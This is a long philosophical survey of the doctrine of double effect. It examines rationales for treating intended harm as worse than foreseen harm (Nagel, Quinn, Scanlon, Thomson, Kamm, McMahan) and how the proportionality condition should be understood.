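Moschella also argues that the strictest rules should apply to what we intend because our choices are fully in our control, whereas results depend partly on chance and on other people. That is true in general, but a tactical bomber who is certain he will kill the neighbours has as much control over their deaths as the terror bomber has over his victims' deaths.

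### Being guided by evil

Thomas Nagel (1980), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, tried to explain the difference by what it is like to pursue a harm. In his example, you need a car to rescue your injured friends, and the only way to make a frightened woman hand over her keys is to twist her small grandchild's arm.

Nagel argues that aiming at something means letting it guide what you do. If you are twisting a child's arm to force someone else to help you, and the child isn't in enough pain, you have to twist harder or try the other arm. But Nagel thinks evil ought to repel us, so if it guides us at all, it should guide us towards getting rid of it. Anyone who aims at evil, even as a means, is therefore doing the opposite of what the evil gives him reason to do. When the child cries out that it hurts, he is giving you a reason to stop, but you are treating his pain as a reason to continue.

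The doctrine prohibits using bad means, but nobody thinks we have a matching duty to use good ones. Nagel's view explains this difference, since a person who aims at something good is already moving in the direction its value favors. He suspected there was also a milder objection to aiming away from something good, as when someone opposes helping the poor because he thinks their anger will bring on a revolution.

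Bennett denied that only the terror bomber steers towards the deaths. The tactical bomber may have to overcome political opposition, evade air defences and repair his bomb-aiming equipment, all to stay on a path that he knows leads to your death. If you survived the first bomb, only the terror bomber would have a reason to drop another, but this affects your prospects only if you have some chance of surviving the first, and the doctrine is meant to apply even when you have none.

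Moschella replies that the tactical bomber's aim shows in how he plans the raid, because he will choose a time when fewer people are nearby and use a more accurate bomb if he has one. This seems right, and he is disposed to plan this way even if he never gets the chance. So Bennett has shown that the difference between the two pilots' aims may not affect anyone's chances of survival, but not that their aims are the same. Nagel still has to explain why the difference matters.

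Bennett later suggested that the phrase "guided by evil" gets its force from the thought of someone drawn to evil for its own sake, which the terror bomber is not. Nagel had already imagined a similar objection, that the arm-twister is really guided by the good of rescuing his friends. The objection is correct if we look at the situation from outside and simply choose the better state of the world. But we also act as particular people, and from that point of view we are trying to produce the child's pain. Nagel thought that both points of view were essential to us and that the conflict between them had no natural resolution. He explains why aiming at harm feels awful but does not settle whether we should defer to that feeling.

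Nelkin and Rickless object to Nagel's use of the word "evil". If it means what is morally wrong, then it is circular to say that an act is wrong because it aims at evil. If it means what is bad for someone, then aiming at evil is sometimes fine, as when we hurt an attacker to stop him. Moschella rejects this example because in her tradition it is wrong to intend harm even to an attacker, and the defender may aim only to stop him. McMahan takes a more moderate view. He thinks intending harm normally counts against an act, but that other facts, which he calls nullifiers, can cancel this. These include the victim's consent, his guilt, and his having a duty to bear the harm, like a citizen summoned for jury service. This would protect Nagel's idea from the counterexample, although we would still need to know why these facts cancel the objection and others don't.

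The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch has tried to say more precisely what the extra fault in intending harm is. He compares two arsonists, both of whom regret their victim's death. Alan takes money to burn down a house, certain that a man inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill the man by burning down the house, and will get nothing if the man survives. Sarch thinks Bobby is more culpable. In his view, both are too little repelled by the death, but Bobby also treats it as something to promote. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, answers that Alan is just as committed to the death, since he too knows that he will not be paid unless the man dies.

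That answer is too quick, because if the man left the house before the fire, Alan could still burn it down and collect his fee, but Bobby would have to go after him. Sarch may still be wrong about how much this adds to Bobby's guilt. Moschella thinks that the two are equally culpable and that a defender of the doctrine can accept this. In her version, some harms that are never right to intend may be right to accept for a good enough reason, and Alan doesn't have one.

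### Treating people as available

Quinn asked what the agent assumes about his victims. His argument for thinking direct agency worse, in outline, is this:

1. People have rights over their lives, bodies and freedom. If someone can be useful to a project only at the cost of one of these, he should normally serve it only voluntarily.
2. A person who harms others through direct agency treats them as if they were there for his purposes.
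3. A person who harms others indirectly may treat their deaths as mattering less than his goal, but he doesn't also assume that he may use them.
4. So direct agency involves an additional offence against the victims, and it takes more to justify.

In one of Quinn's examples, doctors lack the resources to properly treat a new and deadly disease. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, to save as many as possible. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. The same patients might go without treatment in both versions, but only in the second does their illness serve the doctors' purpose. Unlike Boyle and Nagel, Quinn can point to something that the victims themselves might resent.

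Steinhoff doubts that someone who harms a person as a means must think that the person exists for their purposes. Suppose a villain will kill ten children unless you slap the innocent man beside you. If you slap him, you use him to save them, but you need only think that the children's lives outweigh his right not to be slapped. You would think the same if the villain had demanded only that you move your hand and the man's face happened to be in the way. Steinhoff also points out that we use people whenever we ask them the time, so using people can't be wrong in itself. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, similarly objects that one version of the idea would make it wrong to benefit people as a means.

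Quinn's first premise deals with the last two examples, because neither asking the time nor conferring a benefit deprives anyone of something they have a right to. The slap is harder for him. He can say that the offensive assumption lies in your plan, not your feelings, since you treated the man's face as available for your purposes. But this comes close to repeating that you used him, which is what we wanted to explain.

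Quinn also observed that if the civilians had bomb shelters, the terror bomber could succeed only if they cooperated by staying outside, whereas the tactical bomber would not care whether they did. Steinhoff replies that if they had anti-aircraft guns, the tactical bomber would also need them to cooperate, by not firing. Still, while everyone needs other people not to stop him, only the terror bomber also needs the civilians to be there.

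Cases in which the victim is of no use to anyone are a more serious problem for Quinn. Fischer and colleagues imagine saving library books by leaving a bomb next to the unsuspecting Mary, and they think the pointlessness of her death is part of what makes it so objectionable. They argue that if consent and respect are what matter, it makes no difference whether her death helps us, because either way she has not consented and we have not respected her. They quote Kagan's similar remark that "the offensive attitude can be found on both sides of the line."

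Steinhoff compares two drivers who each use a car to push an unconscious person off a bridge. The first wants the body to reserve a parking space below, and the second wants to park where the person is lying. Steinhoff sees no moral difference between them, even if a millionaire will save some starving people once the car is parked. The second driver is a poor example of someone who causes harm as a side effect, however, because he has to move the person before he can park. Quinn put removing a victim as an obstacle in a separate category, eliminative agency, and thought it less offensive than exploiting the victim's presence. Steinhoff's example is some evidence that Quinn was wrong about that, but it is less relevant to the tactical bomber, who doesn't need to remove anybody.

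A defender of Quinn can also accept that indifference is sometimes as bad as exploitation. Quinn claims only that direct agency takes more to justify when other things are equal. It is hard to test this with a killing for a parking space, since no version of the doctrine would allow one, whether the death was intended or merely foreseen. The tactical bomber's victims still have a serious complaint, though.

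Frances Kamm denies that the terror bomber's victims have a stronger claim than the tactical bomber's. She argues that if the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the terror bomber's victims can't cite anything that happens to them as a reason he should not do the same. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, tests this argument with a case in which a man is about to be murdered by his enemy. You could save him by shooting the enemy, but the gun's recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. You then realise that his organs could save several other people and that the enemy might damage the organs, so you shoot the man in the head yourself, and the recoil breaks your bones.

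The man would have died at that moment anyway, so he is no worse off. Yet he seems to have had a right that you not kill him. If so, people can have rights about *how* they come to be killed even when it doesn't change what they lose. Kamm accepts that killing and letting die often differ morally, so she can't easily reject all claims of this kind. McMahan concludes only that the right not to be killed as a means might also be stronger than the right not to be killed as a side effect, which is all his example supports.

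In his earlier paper, McMahan argued that intention can matter even when no right is at stake. An accident victim will die within a day unless a passer-by gives first aid, which would expose her to a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. She is permitted to refuse because of the risk. But suppose the risk doesn't bother her, and she refuses because the victim carries a donor card and two of her friends need transplants. Many people will find this much worse, although the victim has no more right to her help than before. Quinn can't explain the difference, because he held that intention only strengthens rights that people already have. McMahan still thinks there is a special objection to intended harm in such cases, but he can't base it on Quinn's idea that the agent violates a right.

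### What the agent makes her own

In a 2011 defence of the doctrine, Ralph Wedgwood argued that how strongly a bad effect counts against an act depends partly on how deeply the agent is involved in producing it. An agent who intends a harm is more involved than one who only foresees it, so the reason against her act is stronger. Steinhoff objects that Wedgwood merely relabels the distinction and asserts without argument that intending harm is worse.

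This is a little unfair. Most people who reject consequentialism think that killing is worse than letting die, so they already accept that an agent's connection to a harm matters apart from the harm's size. Wedgwood treats intention as another aspect of that connection, which makes the doctrine look less isolated. But Steinhoff is right that we also need to know why intention in particular should count.

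Grisez and Finnis thought the distinction matters because our choices shape who we are. Finnis wrote that a person integrates himself around what he chooses, and Grisez wrote that someone who intends to kill accepts being a killer as part of his moral self. On this view, a spy who tearfully kills his girlfriend to protect his cover has still set his will on her death, even if he regrets it. Lawrence Masek, in *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, also holds that people stand in a closer relation to what they intend than to side effects, and that they sometimes act wrongly for this reason. He doesn't think one explanation has to cover every case, since a murderer, a liar and a coach who sets out to embarrass an opponent may each do wrong for a different reason.

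Accounts like these can seem to focus on the wrong person. If the main reason not to bomb children is the effect on the bomber's character, then the bomber is thinking about himself when he should be thinking about the children. Howard Nye, in *Objective Double Effect*, criticises the "implausible narcissism" of views that make this kind of mistake. A defender can answer that the bomber ruins his character only because killing the children is already a terrible thing to do to them. But then the effect on his character is a consequence of the wrong, and something else must explain why the killing is wrong.

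Nye proposes reading the doctrine as a claim about benefits, on which the good we do for some people counts for less, or not at all, if it comes at the expense of others. The terror bomber's killings need be no worse for his victims than the tactical bomber's, but the lives he saves by means of them do less to justify what he does. Nye therefore doesn't have to meet Bennett's demand for an additional harm when harm is used as a means. But the people the terror bomber saves survive just as those the tactical bomber saves do, and it isn't obvious why their survival should count for less.

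### Solidarity

Stuchlik (2021), in *Intention and Wrongdoing*, defends a strict constraint against intentionally doing serious harm to an innocent person, while allowing foreseen harm in a wider range of circumstances. He grounds this in an ideal of human solidarity. Roughly, his argument seems to be that morality requires each of us to stand with every other innocent person and to treat their good as something that matters to us. On this account, we can stand with someone and still fail to protect them, or even harm them, because one person's good often conflicts with another's. But we can't stand with someone while making their destruction part of our plan, since we would then need things to go badly for them. An intended harm therefore breaks solidarity with the victim in a way that a foreseen harm need not.

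The solidarity account combines Nagel's point about the direction of an aim with Boyle's point about what it is possible to ask of people, without making the agent's character the main concern. It also accounts better than Quinn's view for victims who are merely in the way. Someone who kills them with indifference breaks solidarity too, because he has given their lives no weight. For such cases, Moschella usefully suggests asking whether the pilot would still bomb the target if his own side's prisoners of war were in the camp next door.

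A terror bomber can also appeal to solidarity. Suppose his raid would end the war and save far more innocent people than it killed, including many in the same city. He could say that he stands with all of them and is doing his best for them as a group. Stuchlik's argument requires that we owe solidarity to each person separately, so that the bomber can't make up for betraying one person by rescuing others. Many people believe this about friendship and loyalty, and it may well be true of strangers. But consequentialists will deny it, and the ideal of solidarity alone doesn't show that they are wrong.

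### Doing without a rationale

Steinhoff concludes that no one has yet given a reasonable rationale for the doctrine or for related principles, and suggests that maybe we should stop looking for one. He also objects to Tadros's comparison between using a person's body and forcing him to act for one's goals. Steinhoff says that a man who jumps because you point a gun at him has served your end, but if you throw a man off a bridge, only his body has served it.

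At least one defender of the doctrine, Ramakrishnan, has allowed that there may be no deeper explanation of why intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. This would not refute the doctrine, because moral explanations have to stop somewhere. But the case for it would then depend entirely on our judgments about cases, so we would need cases that differ only in what the agent intends.

Steinhoff's most careful example compares two red buttons, either of which would save five people from a runaway trolley. Pressing the first stops the trolley but also switches on a robot, which throws a man off a bridge to his death. Pressing the second makes the robot throw the man in front of the trolley, and his body stops it. Steinhoff thinks that both acts are wrong, and that saving the same larger number of lives would make either one permissible. His verdict on the first button is surprising, because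 the man's death there is a side effect, as it is in the switch case, where most people think diverting the trolley is permissible. If others share his reaction, part of what troubles us about the footbridge case may be that someone is thrown off the bridge, whatever the person responsible intends.

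## Can an intention make an act wrong?

Someone could agree with Nagel or Quinn that aiming at harm is especially bad and still reject the doctrine, on the grounds that an agent's aims show what kind of person he is but not whether he may do what he does. For a long time, the philosophers who argued this way were mostly consequentialists or close to it. McMahan reports that many of their opponents later joined them, and that by 2009 the doctrine had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers.

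### The pilot and the doctor

Thomson made the objection by imagining a pilot in a just war who asks us whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The bombs will destroy both, and either loss would make the enemy surrender. If the pilot's intention settles the matter, we have to reply that he may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the facility, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson called this a "queer performance". She thought the pilot should look at the facts about the war, the facility and the children, which are the same whatever he intends, and not at himself.

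In Thomson's other example, a dying patient in great pain asks for the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and is delighted that he will die. Thomson agreed that this is a serious fault in the doctor. But if it made giving the drug wrong, the patient would have to go on suffering until a doctor with better motives was available. She thought people are drawn to the doctrine because they confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is bad.

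This example may seem to work only because an early death is no misfortune for this patient. T. M. Scanlon, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, therefore gave a version about war. A commander asks the prime minister whether a raid is permissible. The raid would destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, whose deaths would probably also weaken public support for the war. It would be absurd for her to answer that this depends on which of these effects he intends.

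### Permissibility and meaning

Scanlon distinguishes using moral principles to decide what to do from using them to criticise what someone has done. Suppose you break a promise for profit. We might criticise you for treating profit as a good enough reason. But if you had asked us beforehand why you should keep the promise, we would have said "because you made it", not "because you would be breaking it for profit". Scanlon concludes that breaking the promise is wrong because you made it, and that your motive only shows the mistake in your reasoning.

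Scanlon treats the bombers in the same way. In war, people may use deadly force against a military objective if they take care to limit civilian deaths and those deaths are proportionate. Frightening civilians is not a military objective, so a raid that can only frighten them has no justification, whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys a plant and also demoralises the country is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. So Scanlon condemns ordinary terror bombing as firmly as the doctrine's defenders do, but he does so because it lacks a military justification, not because of the pilot's intention.

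Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance that the agent's reasons give it for the people concerned. A man might visit his aunt in hospital because he loves her or because he hopes to inherit her house. Both visits are permissible, but she would have good reason to feel differently about them. According to Lisa Grover's review of the book, Scanlon thinks that blame depends on meaning and that permissibility only rarely depends on the agent's reasons.

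The blog post *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) describes a test based on Scanlon's work, in which we remove the bad intention from a wrong act and see whether the act is still wrong. It is wrong to buy your neighbour poison to help him kill his wife, but it is also wrong to buy it merely as a favour if you have good reason to think he plans to kill her, so the act can be wrong without the bad intention. But defenders of the doctrine already accept that causing foreseen harm can be wrong, so they need only say that intention sometimes makes a difference.

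Karol Wołk objects that Scanlon attacks a version of the doctrine on which permissibility depends solely on intention. Every standard version also has a proportionality condition. But the pilot and doctor cases are still awkward for any version on which an intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

### Must the pilot look inward?

McMahan replies that the doctrine doesn't require anyone to inspect his own mind. A pilot who wants to act permissibly usually has no settled intention until he has worked out what he may do. A terror bomber already has a plan and needs to know whether he may bomb for the reason he has in mind. We can tell him that he may not. Thomson can still ask whether the bomber may press the button that releases the bombs, given that a pilot with better intentions could press the same button with the same results.

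Matthew Hanser holds that whether an act is permissible depends on how the agent's reasons support it. Roughly, a person acts impermissibly if the reasons he acts on don't justify the act. Amir Saemi (2009), in a paper also called *Intention and permissibility*, argues that the truth lies between Hanser's view and Scanlon's. On Hanser's view, the terror bomber resembles someone who uses a bad argument for a conclusion that a good argument would also support. This explains why we find fault with his reasoning even when bombing the facility would be justified. But a bad argument doesn't make its conclusion false, so Thomson could accept the comparison and say that the bomber's act is permissible even though his reasoning is bad.

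Others deny that the two pilots perform the same act. Richard Holton argues that, in the central cases, changing the intention changes the intentional action. On this view, killing a city's children to frighten it and destroying a factory are different acts, even if the pilots move their hands in the same way. In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) uses the distinction between types of act and particular acts to argue that Thomson misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine. On one use of this distinction, doctors may give the drug because that type of act has a legitimate purpose, but a particular doctor may be at fault in how she comes to give it. This is a sensible answer about the patient, but it seems to concede most of Thomson's view.

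Non-absolutists, such as Wedgwood (2009) in *Degrees of Double Effect*, can also answer that the doctor's malice counts against the injection but the patient's pain counts much more strongly for it. Absolutists can't weigh the two this way, so the example is harder for them.

### Alfred and the poison

Thomson also imagined Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to hasten his dying wife's death. In fact it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thought Alfred may surely give it to her, even though he would be trying to kill her.

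McMahan replies that Alfred may give his wife the drug with an acceptable intention, and may even have a duty to, but that he may not give it to her in order to kill her. His unwillingness to do it for a good reason doesn't make it permissible to do it for a wicked one. Alfred's mistake about the drug complicates the case, since even a loving husband who believed it was poison could not give it to her as a cure. McMahan thinks an act can be permissible relative to the agent's beliefs, his evidence or the facts. Alfred's act is permissible relative to the facts, but this shows nothing special about intention. S. Matthew Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues more generally that Thomson's, Kamm's and Scanlon's cases contain confounding factors, and that intention can matter when we remove them.

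Scanlon objects to the doctrine on the ground that we can choose what to do but can't choose what to see as a reason. Suppose a woman rescues a man she hates, only because his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on a campaign. Defenders of the doctrine might say that she should have saved him for a better reason, but on Scanlon's view she couldn't choose to see one. McMahan answers that her motive is unattractive but not wrongful, since nobody does wrong by saving a life to keep money from a rival. He adds that Scanlon's argument would excuse too much. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger, but sees no reason to and would gain nothing by it. If he can't choose to see her need as a reason, then by Scanlon's argument it seems he can't choose to save her, and so does nothing wrong by letting her die.

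Thomson also objected that if the doctor's injection is wrong, we should be ashamed of wanting her to give it. McMahan denies this. He imagines a commander who has to send either an incompetent pilot with good intentions or a skilled pilot who wants to kill the children in the hospital. If destroying the facility is important enough to justify the deaths, the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will act wrongly. We are mainly responsible for our own intentions, and others have little reason to prevent a wrong act that does no extra harm.

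This seems a good reply, but it is unclear how much disagreement remains. Moschella imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards a politician whose policies he thinks harmful. She thinks this is right if he merely foresees the death, but wrong if he also intends it as a way to end the policies. Frances Kamm discusses a driver who turns a trolley only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track, and says he may turn it. They might agree that the five should live, that someone should throw the switch and that a man who does so intending the death is a villain. If so, they disagree mainly about whether to call his act wrong or only his reason for it.

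### When intention matters anyway

The disagreement is more substantial when an intention affects what the agent does next. McMahan discusses Thomson's loop case, in which a diverted trolley will circle back and kill the five unless it hits the man on the loop. He supposes that after throwing the switch, the bystander finds that she has time to free the man. In the ordinary switch case she would have to free him, but in the loop case she needs his body to stop the trolley, so she has a reason to leave him there. McMahan thinks she must free him anyway, and that if so, she can hardly have been right to send the trolley at him. A critic could say that only the refusal to free him would be wrong, and that her intention matters because it makes the refusal more likely. This kind of case therefore gives a reason to care about intentions but doesn't show that they matter in themselves.

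Everybody agrees that intentions sometimes matter. McMahan mentions someone who has promised to act only with a certain intention, and who would break the promise by acting with a different one. Scanlon imagines that you describe your election strategy to a friend who secretly plans to run for the same office. She does wrong to let you go on, and he thinks this is because you are talking to her on a false assumption. Her intention matters only because it makes the assumption false, so Scanlon calls its importance derivative. Anton Markoč argues that intentions are relevant to permissibility only derivatively.

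Discrimination is harder to explain in this way. A landlord with two suitable applicants may often choose whichever he likes, but he may not reject one because of her race. The refusal and its immediate effects may be the same in both cases, and only his reason differs. A critic can say that the racist refusal is wrong because it adds to a pattern of exclusion, which doesn't depend on this landlord's reasons. The critic could instead say that it is wrong because it insults her, but it insults her because of his reason. If an insult can make a refusal wrong, defenders of the doctrine can ask why treating people's deaths as useful couldn't make a bombing wrong.

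A man who stirs sugar into his rival's coffee, thinking it is arsenic, harms nobody, but most people would say that he acts wrongly and doesn't merely reveal a bad character. Alfred, too, is attempting murder. These cases suggest that an agent's state of mind can affect whether he acts wrongly. But they don't show that intention matters more than foresight, because it would also be wrong to serve coffee he believed was poisoned just to avoid wasting it, even though he would foresee the death without intending it.

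### The consequentialist denial

Thomson, Scanlon and Kamm think that morality limits what we may do to people for the sake of a better result. Consequentialists deny this, so they don't need examples like Alfred to reject the doctrine. If only outcomes determine whether an act is right, and two raids kill and save the same people, the pilots' plans can't make one right and the other wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many of the doctrine's critics aren't consequentialists.

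Bennett, whose view was close to consequentialism, accepted that what the terror bomber does "may be morally all right", as long as the bomber considers the harm to the civilians and looks for less lethal alternatives. He asked the same of the tactical bomber. This view is attractive because it gives each person's death equal weight, however it comes about.

The usual objection is that a surgeon could then kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Consequentialists can reply that such killings would make everyone afraid of hospitals, so real surgeons should never kill patients this way. This is a good reason in practice, but it doesn't apply if nobody would ever find out. Some consequentialists then accept the killing and say that our horror at it is not good evidence. McMahan observes that the doctrine's other critics can't easily say this, because their own arguments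 rely on our reactions to cases. Many people are at least as sure that the surgeon acts wrongly as they are that Alfred doesn't.

Consequentialists can also give intentions some weight if they hold that acting on a bad intention makes the outcome slightly worse. But this would only break ties between acts with otherwise equal outcomes, and the doctrine gives intentions much more weight than that.

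### Exceptions to the rule against killing

Critics who accept limits on harming people need another explanation of the cases. Scanlon's looks at what can justify an exception to a general rule. Suppose you hear that a car carrying medicine to a dying man has stalled, and you could easily restart it. You may leave it to help another car that is carrying medicine for five people, but you may not leave it so that the man will die and five others can have his organs. According to the doctrine, the second choice is wrong because you would intend his death. Scanlon argues that other people's need for rescue justifies an exception to the duty to help him, but their need for his body does not, because they have no claim on it.

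McMahan tests Scanlon's account of bombing with the case of a government that would surrender if support for its unjust war fell below a certain level in a referendum. A bomber could win by killing enough of the war's supporters, without relying on terror. McMahan asks why it should be worse to win directly by killing people than to kill them while destroying a factory, if both win the same just war. Scanlon can answer that killing voters is not a military advantage, but he then has to explain why that matters so much.

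It would also be odd if whether an act is wrong depended entirely on the actual chain of causes. McMahan imagines a tactical bomber who aims at a military facility, but whose raid ends the war because the civilian deaths terrify the enemy into surrendering first. Thomson and McMahan agree that this doesn't make his raid wrong. This is a difficulty for anyone who, like Nye, wants to keep the distinction between means and side effects without appealing to what the agent intends.

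### Foot's negative and positive duties

Foot thought that our negative duty not to harm people is stricter than our positive duty to help them. Her tram driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill one person rather than five. The surgeon would only be letting five people die if he did nothing, so he may not kill to save them. In another of her cases, a doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who can't leave. The bystander's death is a side effect, but using the gas still seems wrong. The doctrine's defenders can't easily call the death disproportionate, since the numbers are the same as in the tram case, so they need another principle to distinguish the two.

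Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, argues that Foot's rule allows too much. Suppose the driver can avoid killing the five only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path. He would still be killing one instead of five, but Kamm thinks he may not press it. The rule also allows too little if Thomson was right at first that a passer-by may throw the switch, since the passer-by would be killing one person instead of letting five die. Kamm thinks the same is true of a driver who has fallen off the trolley and landed beside a switch, and that he may still turn it. She concludes that how someone is killed and how the others are saved usually matter more than who does it.

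### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

In Kamm's view, if we turn the trolley and nothing else threatens the five, their being safe consists in the trolley's moving away, with no further event needed to save them. She thinks we may do something that saves people in this way even if it directly kills someone else, as long as it saves more people than it kills. She also thinks we may act if the saved people's safety itself causes the harm. For example, we may swing the five out of the way on a large turntable, even if their weight in the new position sets off a rockslide that kills someone.

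By contrast, Kamm's principle says we may not use something that merely causes the five to be safe if it directly kills someone, like a bomb that stops the trolley and throws a fragment into a bystander. Nor may we harm someone as a mere means to saving the five, as in the footbridge case. The principle explains why Foot's doctor may not use the gas, which directly kills the bystander and only causes the patients' recovery. Kamm thinks the doctor could use the gas if it were harmless but stirred up air currents that carried dangerous germs to the bystander. The principle may also support her verdict on the loop case, since turning the trolley frees the five from the threat they originally faced.

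Kamm's principle fits the trolley and gas cases better than the doctrine does, but it is much harder to see why it should be true. McMahan cites an argument by Victor Tadros that if these relations mattered apart from anyone's intentions, it should be better for an asteroid to knock the trolley onto one man than to knock a man in front of the trolley, yet neither seems better. Kamm could reply that her principle is about what people may do, not about which accidents to prefer.

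A greater difficulty is that the principle, taken alone, seems to forbid the tactical raid. Destroying the munitions plant helps cause victory, but the same blast kills the neighbours directly, as the bomb does in the trolley case. Someone who accepts the raid would have to add a principle for war, just as the doctrine's defenders have to add one for the gas.

### Thomson's change of mind

Thomson's argument against throwing the switch begins with a case in which the passer-by can let the five die, turn the trolley onto a workman or turn it onto himself. He has no duty to give up his own life. But Thomson thinks that if he isn't willing to die to save the five, he may not kill the workman to save them. She then removes the option of turning the trolley onto himself. If he would not have sacrificed himself, he still can't decently sacrifice the workman. If he would have, he still may not sacrifice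 the workman, who hasn't agreed to do the same and has no duty to. So in either case he must let the five die. The driver is different because he would otherwise kill the five, and Thomson therefore returned to Foot's explanation.

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that what you may decently think yourself entitled to do can differ from what you may do. Suppose you would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five people. You would be in no position to demand that somebody else accept one, but you should still blacken his toenail if that would save them. Thomson could answer that everyone has a duty to accept a blackened toenail, but no one has a duty to die. The principle would then be that we may impose on a person only the harms he already has a duty to bear. Shaver thinks we are surer that the passer-by may turn the trolley than of this principle.

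Kamm finds exceptions to Thomson's principle that you may not impose a harm on someone else that you would not accept yourself for the same end. You may put a shield around the five even if you know that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, and even if you would not use the shield if the trolley would kill you instead. You may also throw a spare life preserver to five drowning people instead of to one, though you needn't give up a life preserver that you need yourself. The shield is better evidence against Thomson, because she treats letting someone die differently from killing. But someone who agrees with her that you may not turn the trolley may also doubt that you may use the shield.

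Thomson thought that people approve of throwing the switch because it seems a less drastic assault than pushing a man. Kamm replies that we would not approve of steering a second trolley into the first if the second ran someone over on the way, even though this too only involves turning a trolley. She is probably right that how drastic the push seems does not fully explain why people judge it differently from throwing the switch.

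McMahan argues that Thomson's later view commits her to something close to pacifism. If a passer-by may not turn a trolley away from five people when this would kill, as a side effect, one person who has not consented, it is hard to see how a tactical bomber may kill civilians who have not consented. Thomson had earlier suggested that war is different because the stakes are higher. But if higher stakes can justify killing bystanders, a passer-by could turn the trolley to save enough people, and we would again have to ask whether he could push a man in front of it to save the same number.

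## What does proportionality require?

If higher stakes can justify killing bystanders, the doctrine needs a standard for how high the stakes must be. The proportionality condition is meant to set that standard by requiring, in Mangan's words, a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the harm. Reading this as permission to act whenever the benefits exceed the harms gives the wrong answer in some very simple cases.

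Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, points out that on Aquinas's view a private person may risk the lives of five attackers, or five hundred, to save her own. If her right depended on weighing the lives at stake, it would weaken as more people attacked her. Even if an innocent life counted for several guilty ones, a large enough gang would still outweigh her. A childless woman also need not consider that her attacker has children. Aquinas even thought it better not to defend oneself with deadly force, so if proportionality demanded the greater good, it would forbid lethal self-defence. He required only that the defender use no more violence than she needs.

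Gury asked in his textbook whether some other duty, such as justice or charity, obliges the agent not to act. Kaczor finds a simple weighing of good effects against harmful ones only in later textbooks. The Jesuit Gerald Kelly, for instance, wrote in 1949 that the good effect must be important enough to "balance or outweigh the harmful effect". Many people now take this later version to be the traditional meaning of the condition.

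### What the condition weighs

Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, lists five standards that Catholic textbook writers used to judge whether a reason was grave enough:

- how bad the harmful effect is
- how far it depends on the act
- how close it is to the act
- how certain it is
- how strong a duty the agent has to prevent it

Dependence presumably concerns how much difference the act makes. A shopkeeper who sells whisky to a man with a failing liver contributes less to his death if ten other shops in the street sell it too. The last standard concerns the agent's role. A ship's captain has duties to his passengers that a passing yachtsman lacks, so the same risk to them may be harder for the captain to justify.

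Closeness is the most doubtful item on the list. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect*, thinks that how directly an act harms someone matters no more in itself, morally, than the colour of her skin. He suspects that we tolerate side effects partly because the good we are doing is more vivid to us than the harm. A defender could drop closeness without much loss, because a harm at the end of a long causal chain is usually also less certain and less dependent on the agent, and the list already includes both factors.

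The certainty of a harm matters on any view, but it isn't obvious how. Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), says that a harm that is sure to happen should weigh more than one that is probable, other things being equal. This may only mean that we should multiply a harm by its probability, so that a one-in-ten chance of fifty deaths counts as five. Or it may mean that a certain death counts for more than a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths. The second rule would give extra protection to people whose deaths we can foresee with certainty.

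A Catholic pamphlet from Evangelization Station adds that effects on society weigh more than effects on one person, and moral effects more than material ones, though none of these standards is quantified.

### Which benefits count

Hurka argues in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that some benefits of a war don't count toward its proportionality, so the test can't be a sum of all benefits and harms. Suppose a country has a just cause for war, and fighting would also end a recession, speed up research and satisfy soldiers who are bored with training. These may be real benefits, but they can't make an otherwise disproportionate war permissible. Hurka proposes counting only the goods contained in the war's just causes, such as stopping an invasion.

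He does allow some secondary aims to count once a sufficient cause exists, as they do in punishment. We may not imprison a man merely because he is likely to commit a crime, but after he has committed one, the judge may set his sentence partly to deter others. Similarly, disarming an aggressor may not justify starting a war, but it can help to justify a war that already has a sufficient cause. Outside war, too, the reason that entitles someone to cause harm seems to limit which benefits can count towards justifying it. A surgeon can't count her interest in a case as a reason for a dangerous operation.

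Because of the same restriction, proportionality does not require the best possible use of resources. Hurka says the Gulf War would not have been disproportionate just because the money spent on it would have done more good as aid to Africa. Khatchadourian observes that a consequentialist, by contrast, may have to give up the good she was pursuing for a greater one.

### Who benefits, who pays and who agrees

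Proportionality also depends on who benefits and who is harmed. Moschella asks us to imagine that the one person on the side track is your eight-year-old daughter and the five are escaped murderers. Few people would think that the numbers, though unchanged, settle whether to divert the trolley. She concludes that weighing benefits and harms looks easy in the trolley cases only because they include no details about the people.

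Moschella argues that in real choices, human goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common unit, so the scholar with the dinner invitation cannot decide by adding them up. She has to consider her commitments and whether she is being faithful to them or fanatical. When one group benefits and another is harmed, the test is usually the Golden Rule, under which the agent considers whether she would accept the choice if she were in the place of those harmed. Moschella therefore restates the condition to let an agent accept a harm as a side effect if doing so does not break another moral norm, for example by unfairly putting one group's good above another's.

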